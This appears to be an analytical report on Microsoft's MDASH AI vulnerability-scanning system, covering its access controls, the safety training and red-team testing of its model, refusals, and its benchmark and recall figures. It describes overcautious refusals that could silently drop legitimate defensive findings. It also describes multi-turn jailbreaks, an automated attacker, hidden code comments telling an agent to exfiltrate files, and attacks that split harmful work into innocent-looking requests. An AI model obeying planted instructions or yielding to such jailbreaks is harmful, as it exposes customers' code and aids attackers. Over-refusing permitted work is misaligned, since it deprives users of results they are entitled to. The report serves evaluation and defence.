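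MDASH is probably still in preview. Microsoft announced the general release of Perception, which uses MDASH's findings, at its Ignite conference in November, but *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists only four blue-team agents and a "Recon Agent" as released. The two products had been closely tied until then, since Perception's preview, which began on 3 August, was for business customers already testing MDASH (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

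### What a customer can scan and what comes back

According to Microsoft's *Unified AI Defense*, a customer gives MDASH a source repository or code folder and settings for the scan. The intended users are application-security and engineering teams and other authorised security staff. Microsoft promises support for popular programming languages, and said in June that the system handled conventional ones such as C and C++ well.

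Microsoft does not mention any check that the customer owns the code. A strict ownership rule would block some of the most valuable scans, because most programs include open-source libraries written by others. Microsoft tells government agencies that MDASH can help find weaknesses in their software supply chain, and its own researchers have scanned the Linux kernel. Without an ownership check, a dishonest customer could scan a popular library and keep the flaws secret. Closed-source products such as Windows are safer from this kind of misuse because MDASH needs source code, which an attacker would have to steal.

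The results come as an HTML report and a file in SARIF, a standard format that other security tools can import. They include the severity of each flaw, the system's confidence in it, the affected paths, details of the proof and suggested fixes. For the guest list, the report might trace the route from the public cancellation form to `cancel`, include the cancellation that triggered the sanitizer, and suggest logging the note before freeing the record. A developer needs all of this to repair the flaw quickly, but everything except the suggested fix would also save an attacker time.

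### What each control prevents

Suleyman and Gallot list five controls that customers get through MDASH. The examples here show what each could prevent if the guest-list company were a customer:

| Control | What it does | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access | Limits what people can see and do according to their job | A temporary worker reads the list of unfixed flaws |
| Tenant isolation | Keeps each customer's data separate | Another MDASH customer sees the company's code |
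| Encryption | Makes data unreadable without a key | A thief reads a stolen copy of the report |
| Audit logs | Record who did what | An employee downloads every finding without leaving a trace |
| Sandbox without internet access | Runs programs in a closed environment | A prover tries its input on the company's public website |

Suleyman and Gallot give no details, such as who holds the encryption keys or how long Microsoft keeps the logs and the customer's code.

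MDASH's findings can appear in Defender, GitHub and Azure DevOps, and role-based access protects them only if a company configures it correctly in each. A contractor who is blocked from the findings in Defender but has broad rights in GitHub may still see the flaws. InfoQ quotes a LinkedIn commenter, Sandesh KS, who warned that one badly configured permission could do enormous damage when agents work across identity systems, financial monitoring and cloud infrastructure. That warning applies more to Perception, whose agents help investigate and repair live systems. MDASH mainly reads and tests code, so a bad setting there is more likely to leak a report.

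The sandbox also protects against the code under test. A library from an unknown developer might contain a hidden comment with instructions for an AI agent to send the customer's files to an outside server. If an agent in the sandbox followed them, the transfer would fail. But many programs download other libraries while they build, so unless the customer or Microsoft supplies these in advance, the isolation could make the build fail and leave the prover with nothing to run.

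These controls protect customers from outsiders and from their own staff, but do little to stop an approved customer from misusing the results. The logs look much the same whether a company scans a library because its own products depend on it or because it plans to attack the library's other users. Customer approval is therefore the main protection against this kind of misuse, but Microsoft has said less about it than about the other controls.

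### A model that works only inside MDASH

Microsoft distributes MAI-Cyber-1-Flash solely for use within MDASH, so customers don't get a general chatbot that they can ask for malware. Requests to the model pass through MDASH's harness, where Microsoft says it has added guardrails to monitor and control them. Microsoft has not described how these guardrails work.

This restriction may not last. In July, Suleyman and Gallot said that Perception would soon use the model for many other security tasks. The model's successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, is due to be available only in Microsoft's security products, which is a looser limit than allowing it only in MDASH. Perception is now generally available, so adding either model to it could give far more organisations indirect access.

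Attackers without MDASH can also use the open-source systems from the AI Cyber Challenge or, as Forescout's tests suggest, a strong general model with simple prompts. Restricting MDASH denies them a well-engineered system, which probably slows them down and costs them money, but they can still automate the search for vulnerabilities. If Microsoft is right that the harness matters more than any particular model, it is more important to control access to the harness than to the model.

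### Training the model to refuse attacks

Microsoft trained MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to carry out defensive tasks, such as patching bugs, but not offensive ones, such as deploying malware. It also trained the model to "forget" material that could help with harm unrelated to security, including weapons development, violence, self-harm and child endangerment. Some other security models have fewer safeguards so that professionals can use them freely. Microsoft decided against this for its first security model because weaker safeguards could make malicious use or accidental harm more likely.

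Defence is hard to separate from attack in MDASH's own work. Microsoft trained the model to generate proofs of concept, which make a program misbehave. In the guest list example, the model should send a cancellation that triggers the sanitizer, but it should presumably refuse to work out how to fill the freed memory with data that gives an outsider control of the server. Both tasks begin with the same flaw and analysis, so the model may have only a few words of context to tell them apart.

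This training also covers only one of the system's models, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. MDASH sends its hardest tasks to GPT-5.4, which has its own safeguards. Even if MAI-Cyber-1-Flash refused every improper request, that would not show what a determined customer could get from the whole system.

### How Microsoft tested the safeguards

After training, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, began an assessment in four parts.

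The team first tested the model's ability to write malware, find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, develop complete exploits, and carry out long, multi-step tasks that require planning. The tests ran in an isolated network with no access to the internet or Microsoft's working systems. Microsoft has not published the results. The model's scores of zero on ExploitGym may reflect refusals as well as inability.

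The second part used automated attacks. A jailbreak is one or more prompts that get a model to do something its training should prevent. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker might begin with innocent questions about how the guest list stores names and gradually move towards taking over the server. Microsoft used PyRIT, its software for testing AI systems with such attacks, to build an autonomous attacker that generated new attacks, adapted them and evaluated the results. The system "drew on more than one million multi-turn jailbreak conversations".

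It is unclear whether that number refers to a million conversations with this model or a million older ones used as raw material. Microsoft also does not say how many attacks succeeded. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 of a million attacks would have worked, and an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The number of successes and what the model did in each are therefore more informative than the size of the test.

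In the third part, security experts worked directly with the model to draw out its full abilities, including using tools and acting without help. They also placed it in realistic workflows where people took part, and looked at whether several outputs that might each seem harmless could add up to something more serious. For example, one answer might locate a flaw, another might supply an input that reaches it, and a third might explain how the program arranges its memory. This test is especially relevant to MDASH, which splits its work into many narrow requests, but Microsoft has not reported what the experts found.

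Finally, an independent third party did its own assessment and reported no critical-severity findings. That is better evidence than Microsoft's word alone, but Microsoft does not name the assessor or say how long it had, which tools it could use, or whether it tested the model inside MDASH. The assessor could also still have found many less severe problems, including high-severity ones. To judge the result, a customer would need to know the assessor's severity scale, how many findings there were at each level, and which ones Microsoft fixed before release.

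Other researchers cannot easily fill these gaps. They would need Microsoft's approval to use the model, and comparing it with other models would require running it outside MDASH, which is out of scope. The July assessment also covered only the first model. When MAI Cyber 2 Flash replaces it in December, customers will need new test results, because a more capable model could do more harm if its safeguards failed.

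### The cost of caution

Microsoft warns that the model's safeguards may activate when a request is ambiguous, lacks context or resembles harmful activity, even if the user has a legitimate defensive purpose. Microsoft chose this cautious setting for the initial release and says it may adjust the setting after more testing.

In an ordinary chatbot, the user sees a refusal and can explain the request. In MDASH, an agent usually makes the request, so the customer may see only its effect on the results:

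- If an auditor's request fails, the report may simply omit a flaw.
- If the agent playing the attacker in a debate won't describe an attack, the developer agent may win too easily and the finding may disappear.
- If a prover won't build an input, the finding may remain unproven and end up low on an engineer's list.

Microsoft does not say whether its reports distinguish a refusal from an ordinary failure. The harness could also pass refused requests to GPT-5.4. The customer might then notice a slower or more expensive scan instead of missing results.

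Even rare refusals could matter because one finding can require many calls. Suppose a proof takes ten calls and the safeguards stop 1% of calls at random. If a single refusal ended the attempt, refusals would cause almost 10% of proofs to fail. Real refusals would probably be more common for code that handles passwords or network traffic, where a test looks most like an attack and a missed flaw can do the most damage.

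Some evidence suggests that refusals are a limited problem. Microsoft says it ran its benchmarks on the release version, including its safety training, and MDASH still scored about 96% on CyberGym when any crash counted as a success. Refusals therefore can't have permanently blocked many of those tasks, although GPT-5.4 may have completed some of them after a refusal. The benchmark uses known flaws in open-source code, so it may not show how the model would handle a company's private log-in system.

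A customer could check for model refusals by scanning an old version of its code with flaws it has since fixed. If MDASH found most of the flaws but repeatedly failed to prove the ones in log-in or networking code, refusals would be one possible cause. Repeating the scan with a different set of models would help to distinguish refusals from inputs that are hard to build. The customer might also be able to tell from the audit logs, if they record the model's answers as well as who started the scan.

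## How well it detects flaws in Microsoft's own code

Microsoft has tested MDASH on its own code in three ways. It has run the system on old code containing flaws it has since fixed, on a driver containing planted flaws, and on Windows to look for unknown flaws. Only the first two tests measure recall, but the third is the job Microsoft built MDASH to do.

### Planted flaws in a practice driver

StorageDrive is a sample device driver, a program that lets Windows work with a piece of hardware. Microsoft uses it to interview security researchers who specialise in attack. It contains 21 deliberate vulnerabilities, including use-after-frees, missing checks on requests from other programs, and locking errors, which let two parts of the driver change the same data at once. Others are integer-handling errors. For example, if the guest-list program multiplied the number of guests by the size of a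 record and the result was too big for its variable, the result could wrap round to a small number, and the program would reserve too little memory.

Microsoft says that MDASH, with its default settings, found all 21 flaws in StorageDrive and reported no false positives. The company chose StorageDrive because it had never published the code, so the flaws should not have been in any language model's training data.

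Microsoft describes one run and does not say whether there were others. If MDASH had a 95% chance of finding each flaw in a run, it would find all 21 in about one run in three, and there would be an 88% chance that at least one of five runs was perfect. A perfect run is therefore good evidence of a high detection rate, but MDASH may not repeat it every time.

Microsoft concludes from the test that MDASH can "approximate professional offensive researchers". It gives no human score, although it presumably knows how many of the 21 flaws a good candidate finds in an interview. Nor does it give a score for a single model or an ordinary coding agent. If one of those also found 20 or 21, the test would be too easy to show what MDASH's hundred agents add.

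The absence of false positives may not carry over to Windows. The auditors had plenty of real flaws to report in a small driver with 21 of them, but real flaws are much rarer in well-reviewed Windows code. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because an interviewer needs flaws that a candidate can find and explain in a limited time. The double free in IKEEXT spanned six files, so it would be hard to find and explain in an interview.

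### Past flaws in two Windows components

For a more realistic test, Microsoft ran MDASH on pre-patch versions of two Windows drivers to see whether it would find flaws that MSRC had confirmed over five years. The drivers were `clfs.sys`, for the CLFS logging component, and `tcpip.sys`, which handles network traffic. Microsoft reports that MDASH found 96% of the 28 cases in `clfs.sys`, which must mean 27, and all seven in `tcpip.sys`.

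These are natural flaws in code that experts had already reviewed heavily, so this test is more convincing than StorageDrive. However, Microsoft attributes part of the CLFS result to the plugin that builds test files for that component.

Microsoft does not report how many other findings MDASH produced during these scans. The 27 CLFS flaws could have been among 35 findings or 3,500, and the recall would be the same. Microsoft also does not explain what counted as finding a flaw again. A strict rule would require a finding to identify the same error in the same place and survive the debate, or even come with a working proof. A loose rule might accept an auditor's remark that a function handles memory dangerously, and someone who already knows the right answer can easily read too much into such a vague remark.

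The choice of components matters too. Microsoft calls the results the "strongest internal numbers we publish", so it may have tested other components and got lower scores.

Recall on known flaws may also be higher than recall on all flaws, because the flaws that people have found are probably easier to find than the rest. The remainder can be large. The test used seven past `tcpip.sys` cases from five years, but 10 of the 16 new flaws that Microsoft announced in May 2026 were also in that driver. Some of the 10 may have been in recently added code, and Microsoft may not have used every past case. Even so, finding all seven known flaws is weak evidence of what share of all the driver's flaws MDASH would find.

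### How much the small numbers can show

All three recall figures come from few flaws, so luck could have affected them. A 95% interval gives a range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well:

| Test | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive | 21 of 21 | 100% | 84–100% |
| `clfs.sys` | 27 of 28 | 96% | 82–99.9% |
| `tcpip.sys` | 7 of 7 | 100% | 59–100% |

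The method, called an exact binomial interval, includes every true detection rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the one observed or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of one as low or lower. A system that finds 84% of flaws would find all 21 in StorageDrive only about once in 40 tries, and one that finds 59% would find all seven in `tcpip.sys` about as often. A system that finds 80% would find all seven about one time in five, so the perfect score is compatible with missing a fifth of such flaws.

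The StorageDrive interval also includes 86%, the share of planted flaws that the seven finalists in DARPA's contest found between them. The contest used different code, so this is not a fair comparison. Even in a fair one, a perfect score on 21 flaws would not be enough to show that MDASH has a higher detection rate.

The calculation treats the flaws as independent random draws from all the flaws of interest. That assumption is questionable here because several CLFS flaws may result from the same mistake in reading a log file, and a specialist that catches one would then tend to catch them all. In that case, the 28 cases contain less information than 28 unrelated flaws would, and the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show. The intervals also don't correct for a biased test. If MDASH had already seen some of the answers, more cases of the same kind would narrow the interval around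 the wrong number.

### Had MDASH seen the answers?

Information about the answers could have leaked into MDASH before the test, most obviously through the specialists, which Microsoft's team built from past CVEs. If those CVEs included any of the 28 CLFS cases, MDASH had an unfair advantage on those cases.

Microsoft does not say whether it used the test cases to build the specialists or kept them aside for testing only. Kim's later account of how the team fills gaps in the specialists' coverage does not make this clear either. If the team used CLFS flaws to fill gaps and then measured recall on the same flaws, the score would partly measure how thoroughly it had filled them.

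Suppose 20 of the 28 CLFS cases had influenced a specialist and MDASH found all 20. It would then have found seven of the other eight, a recall of 88% with an interval from 47% to 99.7%. The headline figure would barely change, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

The language models' training data may also have included descriptions of these flaws. Windows source code is private, but researchers often publish analyses of a flaw once a patch is out, as Chen and Miller did for IKEEXT. A model trained on such an analysis of a CLFS flaw might recognise the faulty function even if it had never been trained on the source code. Microsoft chose StorageDrive to avoid this risk, but reports no check for it in the tests on past flaws.

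A project's history could also leak answers, because MDASH analyses past commits when it prepares a codebase. For a fair test, the history has to end before the patch, since a later commit could show exactly which lines the developers changed. Microsoft says that the code came from before the patches but does not mention the history. Including earlier patches would be fair, because a real user of MDASH would have had them at the time.

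An outside project took more precautions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tests how many flaws AI agents find in twelve parts of Windows 11, using compiled programs from a December 2025 update. The researchers turned off the agents' web tools and blocked connections to other computers, including Microsoft's site for security advisories. A published fix could still have been in a model's training data, so they also compared the dates of later public fixes with each model's training cutoff or release date. They also gave the models a budget and compared the number of distinct findings at three million output tokens per search.

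Microsoft could check its own results in much the same way by separating the 35 past cases into those made public before and after the models' training cutoffs, then leaving out any that had influenced a specialist. Few cases might remain, but a score of five out of six on them could be more useful than 27 out of 28 on a set that may include cases the models or specialists had already learned from.

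Leakage may be harder to rule out in future tests. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that the MDASH team gave data from past scans of internal projects to Microsoft AI when the two groups worked on MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Kim did not say which projects, or how much of the data went into training. If StorageDrive or CLFS was among them, a new test with that model would no longer use unseen code. This does not affect the May results, which Microsoft published before it added the model to MDASH.

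Microsoft says the recall figures cover a limited number of cases in its own code and do not by themselves predict how many future CLFS flaws MDASH will find. It considers the new flaws MDASH has found a better guide to future performance.

### The 16 flaws announced in May

The 16 CVEs that Microsoft announced on 12 May 2026 are the best evidence that MDASH can help to find flaws that experienced people and older tools had missed. They avoid the main kind of leakage because the flaws were new, so nobody could have built a specialist from their patches or trained a model on analyses of them.

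Ten were in `tcpip.sys` and two in IKEEXT. The others were in Windows components for web traffic, log-ins and looking up internet addresses, and in an old remote-access program called Telnet. Most were within reach of an attacker on the network who had no password. Their effects varied a lot:

| What an attacker could do | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Run code from another machine | 4 | 1 |
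| Crash a system or use up its resources | 0 | 6 |
| Read data that should be private | 0 | 2 |
| Get past a security feature | 0 | 2 |
| Gain extra rights on a machine | 0 | 1 |

One of the Critical flaws was in Netlogon, which handles log-ins across a company's network. The code did not properly limit the length of a field in a directory query, so the data could overrun the space reserved for it. The same error in the guest-list program would be to set aside 32 characters for a name and then copy in whatever the guest typed. The Record's *Microsoft on pace to break annual vulnerability record* (2026) reports Microsoft as saying that an attacker who had not signed in might be able to run code on the server that checks a company's log-ins. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

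Microsoft's announcement presents all 16 CVEs as part of that day's Patch Tuesday, but later says the company patched two of them in April, the use-after-free in `tcpip.sys` and the double free in IKEEXT. Both are Critical, and the post describes them in detail. By Microsoft's dates, the May update contained 14 of the flaws, including two of the four Critical ones. This affects comparisons with the rest of the month's fixes, but not the total that MDASH found.

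CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counted 130 vulnerabilities in the May update, including 30 rated Critical and 66 in Windows. The 14 flaws credited to MDASH were about 11% of the total and 21% of those in Windows. That is a substantial share for a system that Microsoft had only just made public, but other methods, or uses of MDASH that Microsoft did not list, accounted for most of the fixes.

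### What a count of 16 leaves out

Microsoft has not said how many findings its engineers had to check to get the 16 published CVEs, so the list doesn't show what share of the findings were real. That share would be four in five if the engineers checked 20 findings, but only one in 50 if they checked 800. At two hours per finding, checking would have taken 40 hours in the first case and 1,600 in the second.

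It is also unclear how much human work went into the search itself. The Record reported that MDASH found the flaws without any human researcher identifying them first, but Microsoft says only that the system "helped researchers find" them. Those researchers, who included Microsoft's Windows attack specialists, may have chosen which files to scan or written plugins. The specialists look for Windows flaws anyway, so the relevant comparison is with what they would have found in the same time without MDASH, but Microsoft has not published one.

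The list also doesn't show what MDASH missed. To calculate recall, Microsoft would need to know how many flaws remained in the code it scanned. The June update suggests that some did. Microsoft's list of finds for June included further flaws in the web-traffic driver `http.sys` and the Windows DNS client, two components that were also on the May list. The June flaw in `http.sys` was much more serious than the May one. MDASH might have missed it at first, or it might have found both flaws at the same time and Microsoft's developers took longer to fix the June one.

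Microsoft could measure missed flaws without leakage by saving MDASH's full report on `tcpip.sys` and comparing it with the flaws that outsiders report in the same version of the code over the following year. If outsiders reported 10 flaws and the saved report already contained eight of them, MDASH would have a recall of 80% on flaws that nobody knew about at the time of the scan. The test would still favour flaws that people can find, but it would give a better estimate than the past cases of how many unknown flaws MDASH misses.

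### Later Patch Tuesdays

In mid-June, Microsoft listed 10 more CVEs as that month's discoveries. It said teams working on Windows, Azure and its log-in systems now used MDASH alongside their existing reviews. Seven of the 10 flaws could let an attacker run code from another machine. The integer overflow in `http.sys` and a use-after-free in the Windows kernel both scored 9.8. Three of the 10 were in Hyper-V, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine and has to keep them apart.

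MDASH's finds compare with the monthly totals as follows, with the two April fixes moved to the right month. The June total comes from CrowdStrike's *June 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026).

| Month | All flaws fixed | Listed as MDASH finds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| May 2026 | 130 | 14 | 11% |
| June 2026 | 206 | 10 | 5% |

These shares are probably minimums, since Microsoft did not say its lists were complete. The drop from May to June is too small, and the lists too selective, to suggest that MDASH was running out of flaws to find.

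The monthly totals then rose steeply. Microsoft fixed 570 vulnerabilities in July 2026, compared with 137 a year earlier, but has not said that MDASH discovered them all (Windows Central, *Windows 11's massive July 2026 update fixes 570 vulnerabilities*, 2026). The total rose to 974 in September (Arghire, *Microsoft Patches Record 974 Vulnerabilities, Including Two Exploited Zero-Days*, 2026) and 1,413 in October (Ahmed, *Microsoft Fixes 1,413 Vulnerabilities in Record October Patch Tuesday Update*, 2026). For November, Krebs on Security gives 1,093, while Nair counts 1,235 (*Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability*, 2026). Totals often differ because analysts disagree about what to include, such as flaws in the Edge browser or fixes released earlier in the month.

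MDASH cannot be credited with the whole increase, because Microsoft also had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in widely used software. ProPublica obtained slides from an internal Microsoft meeting in May showing that in April Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint alone, a product organisations use to share documents. These figures are not directly comparable with the 16 flaws in the MDASH announcement, because the SharePoint bugs were still awaiting repair, the 16 had already become CVEs, and the two searches covered different code.

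The two sources of finds may also overlap. In July, Microsoft said that the Windows division ran MDASH with several models, including leading vulnerability-finding models from other companies, which it did not name. If Mythos was one of them, a flaw it found while running as part of MDASH would count as a success for both. Microsoft could separate their contributions by running Mythos in a simple harness and MDASH with its usual models on the same code.

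A monthly total also depends on how quickly developers fix what the tools find. ProPublica reports that by mid-May Microsoft had not patched most of the hundreds of serious bugs that Mythos had found in products such as Teams and Microsoft 365. The SharePoint team planned to deal with the critical bugs first, the important ones in August, and about 300 moderate ones later. October's record could therefore include flaws that a tool found in spring. Likewise, the 10 finds listed in June may understate what MDASH had found by then.

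### From Windows to Linux

FORGE Labs has since used MDASH on code that Microsoft does not control. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) covers the lab's move from Windows to the Linux kernel. Five weeks later, Zhang published the lab's Linux results, including the 38 accepted fixes from 59 reports. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave an ordinary user of a Linux machine full control of it.

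The Linux results differ from the Windows results as evidence because the kernel's own developers, who had no stake in MDASH's reputation, had to accept the fixes. Microsoft owns the Windows code, confirms its flaws through MSRC and decides which to announce. By the time Zhang published, the kernel developers had accepted fixes equal in number to about 64% of the reports. The remaining 36% are not necessarily false positives, because some reports may be awaiting a decision or share a fix with others. The 64% also doesn't measure how many of the raw findings were correct, since people can discard weak ones before reporting any.

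The eight exploits are stronger evidence of severity, because a flaw that allows full control of a machine is hard to dismiss as harmless. At least eight of the 59 flaws are serious, and there may be more, because the researchers may not have tried to exploit the rest.

Neither set of results shows how well MDASH works when a customer's staff run it on their own code. Microsoft's announcement and June update describe what Microsoft's teams found and give no figures from the preview customers. Those figures would be especially useful to organisations without specialists to write plugins or sort through doubtful findings. Even a small sample would help if it included how much code was scanned, how many findings MDASH reported, how many the customer's engineers confirmed, and how long the checking took.

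## How well it scores on the CyberGym benchmarks

CyberGym allows MDASH to be compared with other systems, because any developer can run an agent on the same 1,507 public tasks. Microsoft's tests on its own code include no results from other systems. A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, built the benchmark and keeps a leaderboard. The tasks are known flaws from 188 open-source projects, so a high score shows that a system can reproduce flaws others have already found.

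### From a description to a crash

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, took the flaws from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. For each flaw, they identified the change that fixed it and kept two versions of the program, from just before and just after the fix. If the guest-list program were one of the projects, a task would go like this:

1. The agent receives the unpatched source code and a short description, such as "`cancel` reads a guest's name after freeing the guest's record". GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions by rewording the developers' notes on each fix.
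2. The agent reads the code and creates an input, here a cancellation with a note.
3. It submits the input to a copy of the unpatched program with a sanitizer inside and sees what happens. If the program doesn't crash, the agent can change the input and try again.
4. The evaluator runs the input on both versions. Under the original rule, the agent succeeds if the sanitizer stops the old program but not the patched one.

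The last step checks that the crash comes from the flaw in the description. If an input crashes the software both before and after the fix, probably either it triggered a different flaw or the fix was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues cite estimates that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to find a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the best result in their own tests, at 22.0%.

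CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much help the agent gets:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of that, plus a record of where the program crashed on a working input |
| 3 | All of that, plus the fix and the patched code |

Level 0 is the closest to what MDASH does for a customer, but the leaderboard ranks agents at level 1, which Microsoft also used in May. The description given at level 1 usually includes the type of flaw, its cause and roughly where it is. Suleyman and Gallot call CyberGym the "gold standard benchmark" for finding real vulnerabilities in large codebases, which overstates what a level 1 score measures.

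Still, systems that are better at reproducing flaws may also be better at discovering them. On the website for *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues report running two models on the latest code of 431 projects without giving them any descriptions of flaws. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven. They say that performance on CyberGym correlates strongly with real-world discovery, but two models are weak evidence for a correlation.

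The benchmark also covers only memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, almost all in C and C++ code. A high score is therefore not evidence that a system can find other kinds of flaws, such as a missing permission check that lets one guest cancel another guest's booking.

### MDASH's scores from May to July

Microsoft published three scores in 2026. The task counts follow from the percentages:

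| Date | What changed | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First published result | 88.45% | 1,333 |
| 2 June | Rebuilt pipeline, same models | 96.55% | 1,455 |
| 27 July | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash added, with GPT-5.4 for hard tasks | 95.95% | 1,446 |

In the model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft says that replacing 80% of MDASH's models with the new one raised the score from 88.4% to 95.95%. The dates don't support this, because MDASH had already passed 95.95% without the new model. Microsoft announced the 96.55% score almost eight weeks before the model's release. The 88.4% is the May score, which came from the old pipeline as well as the old models.

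MDASH's score was nine tasks lower with the new model than in June. Two runs of the same system could easily differ by nine tasks out of 1,507, so the drop doesn't show that the new model made MDASH worse. Microsoft can credit the model with keeping the score about level while taking over most of the work, at half the cost of the earlier configuration. To isolate the model's effect on detection, Microsoft would have to run the same version of the pipeline with the old models and with the new one, and count successes the same way each time.

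### Three ways to count a success

The counting turns out to matter a great deal. On 13 August, Suleyman and Gallot added a note to their post that distinguishes three scoring rules and gives MDASH's result under each:

| Rule | What counts as a success | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-crash | At least one input crashes the program through any flaw, known or unknown | 96% | about 1,446 |
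| Target (any-of) | At least one of the agent's inputs triggers the known flaw | 90.4% | about 1,362 |
| Final-submission | The agent picks a single input, and that one triggers the known flaw | 86.3% | about 1,301 |

Suppose the guest-list program has a second flaw, in a page that imports names from a file. The program reserves 32 characters for each name and copies in whatever the file contains. The task's description covers only the use-after-free in `cancel`. MDASH submits two inputs, and both crash the old program:

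- File A contains a very long name. It also crashes the patched program, because the developers fixed only `cancel`.
- File B is a cancellation with a note. It does not crash the patched program.

MDASH passes under the any-crash rule with either file, and under the any-of rule because of File B. If it submits File A as its final answer, it fails under the final-submission rule. Without File B, it would also fail under the any-of rule.

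In about 84 tasks, MDASH crashed the program without triggering the right flaw. In about 61 more, it had a correct input but submitted a different one. Microsoft says it filtered out doubtful crashes, and that filtering may have caused a few of these failures.

Crashes caused by the wrong flaw can still be useful. During the original evaluation, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed patched programs, and from these Wang and colleagues identified 17 incomplete fixes and 10 previously unknown flaws. But a prover in MDASH has to confirm one particular finding. A real scan has no patched version to compare with, so the system has to work out which input proves which flaw. Of the three rules, only the final-submission rule tests that ability.

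### Did the July chart compare like with like?

Microsoft's July announcement included a chart with MDASH at 95.95% and four rivals between 83.2% and 85.6%. According to SecurityWeek, the models MDASH beat included Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. MDASH's figure was an any-crash score. Microsoft has not said which scoring rule it used for the rivals' figures, but they were probably target scores.

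The Suleyman and Gallot post originally put MDASH 12 points above Mythos, which implies Mythos scored about 84%. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*, a rival company's account of the leaderboard in August 2026, lists Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It also explains that a success on CyberGym means crashing the old program but not the patched one. So Microsoft seems to have taken its rivals' scores from the leaderboard and compared them with an MDASH score that used a looser definition of success.

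MDASH's lead depends on which of its own scores one uses:

| MDASH score | Lead over Mythos 5 (83.8%) | Lead over the chart's best rival (85.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any-crash, 95.95% | about 12 points | about 10 points |
| Any-of, 90.4% | 6.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Final-submission, 86.3% | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |

The middle row is probably the fairest comparison. MDASH is ahead in all three rows, so the claim that it beat Mythos holds up, but the margin was likely about half what Microsoft advertised. When Suleyman and Gallot revised their post in August, they removed the 12-point claim and labelled the 96% as an any-crash score, but kept the chart. By then, Microsoft's *Optimizing the frontier* had repeated the 12-point lead and said the system had "landed at No.1" on the benchmark.

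Even with the same rule, the number of attempts could differ. The CyberGym website lists the trials behind each entry, and a success in any one of them counts, so extra trials can raise a score. A system with more than 100 agents also makes many attempts within a single trial. Comparing MDASH with Mythos 5 therefore shows how each performed when its developer ran it, not how Mythos 5 would perform inside MDASH.

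### The rule behind the May score

The same problem affects the comparison between MDASH's own scores. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* gives June's result as an any-crash score. Microsoft did not name a rule for May's result, but the target rule is again the most likely, because the CyberGym website was then ranking agents by the share of target flaws they reproduced, and Microsoft presented its 88.45% as the highest score on that leaderboard. However, MDASH submitted its inputs automatically and collected "flags" in return, and during a task the agent gets feedback only from the unpatched program. If Microsoft simply counted flags, the May score might include crashes from other flaws.

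If May's figure was a target score, a large part of the jump to 96.55% came from counting differently. The nearest later equivalent is July's 90.4%, only about two points, or 29 tasks, above May's score. The June rebuild would have helped much less than the eight-point rise suggests. That would weaken the best available evidence for Microsoft's view that the harness matters more than the models. Microsoft could clear this up by publishing the May and June scores under all three rules, since it presumably still has the inputs that MDASH submitted.

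### The leaderboard since August

MDASH no longer leads. TrendAI published this selection from the August leaderboard:

| Rank | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AESIR (TrendAI) | 97.0% |
| 2 | Sangfor AI | 93.2% |
| 3 | Whitzard (Fudan University) | 91.2% |
| 4 | MDASH (Microsoft) | 91.0% |
| 5 | Wiz Atlas | 90.9% |
| 6 | DoGNAVY (DARKNAVY) | 90.8% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 84.5% |
| 12 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 83.8% |

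TrendAI gives MDASH 91.0%, whereas Suleyman and Gallot say its leaderboard score is 86.3%. These sources may have used different dates or different columns. The 91.0% could also be the June run's target score. It is about nine tasks higher than July's 90.4%, and June's any-crash score was higher than July's by the same number of tasks. In that case, the leaderboard would have held results from two versions of MDASH, one with the new model and one without.

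MDASH's rank therefore depends on the scoring rule. A score of 86.3% would put it below Wiz Atlas and DoGNAVY in this table, but those systems would probably lose points too if they had to pick a single input. Stronger general models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since August, so the order may have changed.

Scores near the top are close, with only 0.4 points, or six tasks, between third and sixth place. A more robust pattern is that specially built systems hold the first six places and scored at least six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. TrendAI concludes that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50, but in its own table the gap between its system and OpenAI's model is 12.5 points.

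### Why MDASH failed tasks

MDASH failed 174 tasks in May, and Microsoft described two patterns among the failures. The first was searching in the wrong place. In 82% of the cases where a finding concerned the wrong part of the code, the task's description was vague and named no function or file. For example, an auditor given only "a memory error in name handling" could search the import page instead of `cancel`.

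The 82% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of all 1,507 descriptions are vague. If half were, the figure would show that vagueness makes mistakes much more likely, but if 80% were, it would show almost nothing. Microsoft also doesn't say how many of the 174 failures involved the wrong code.

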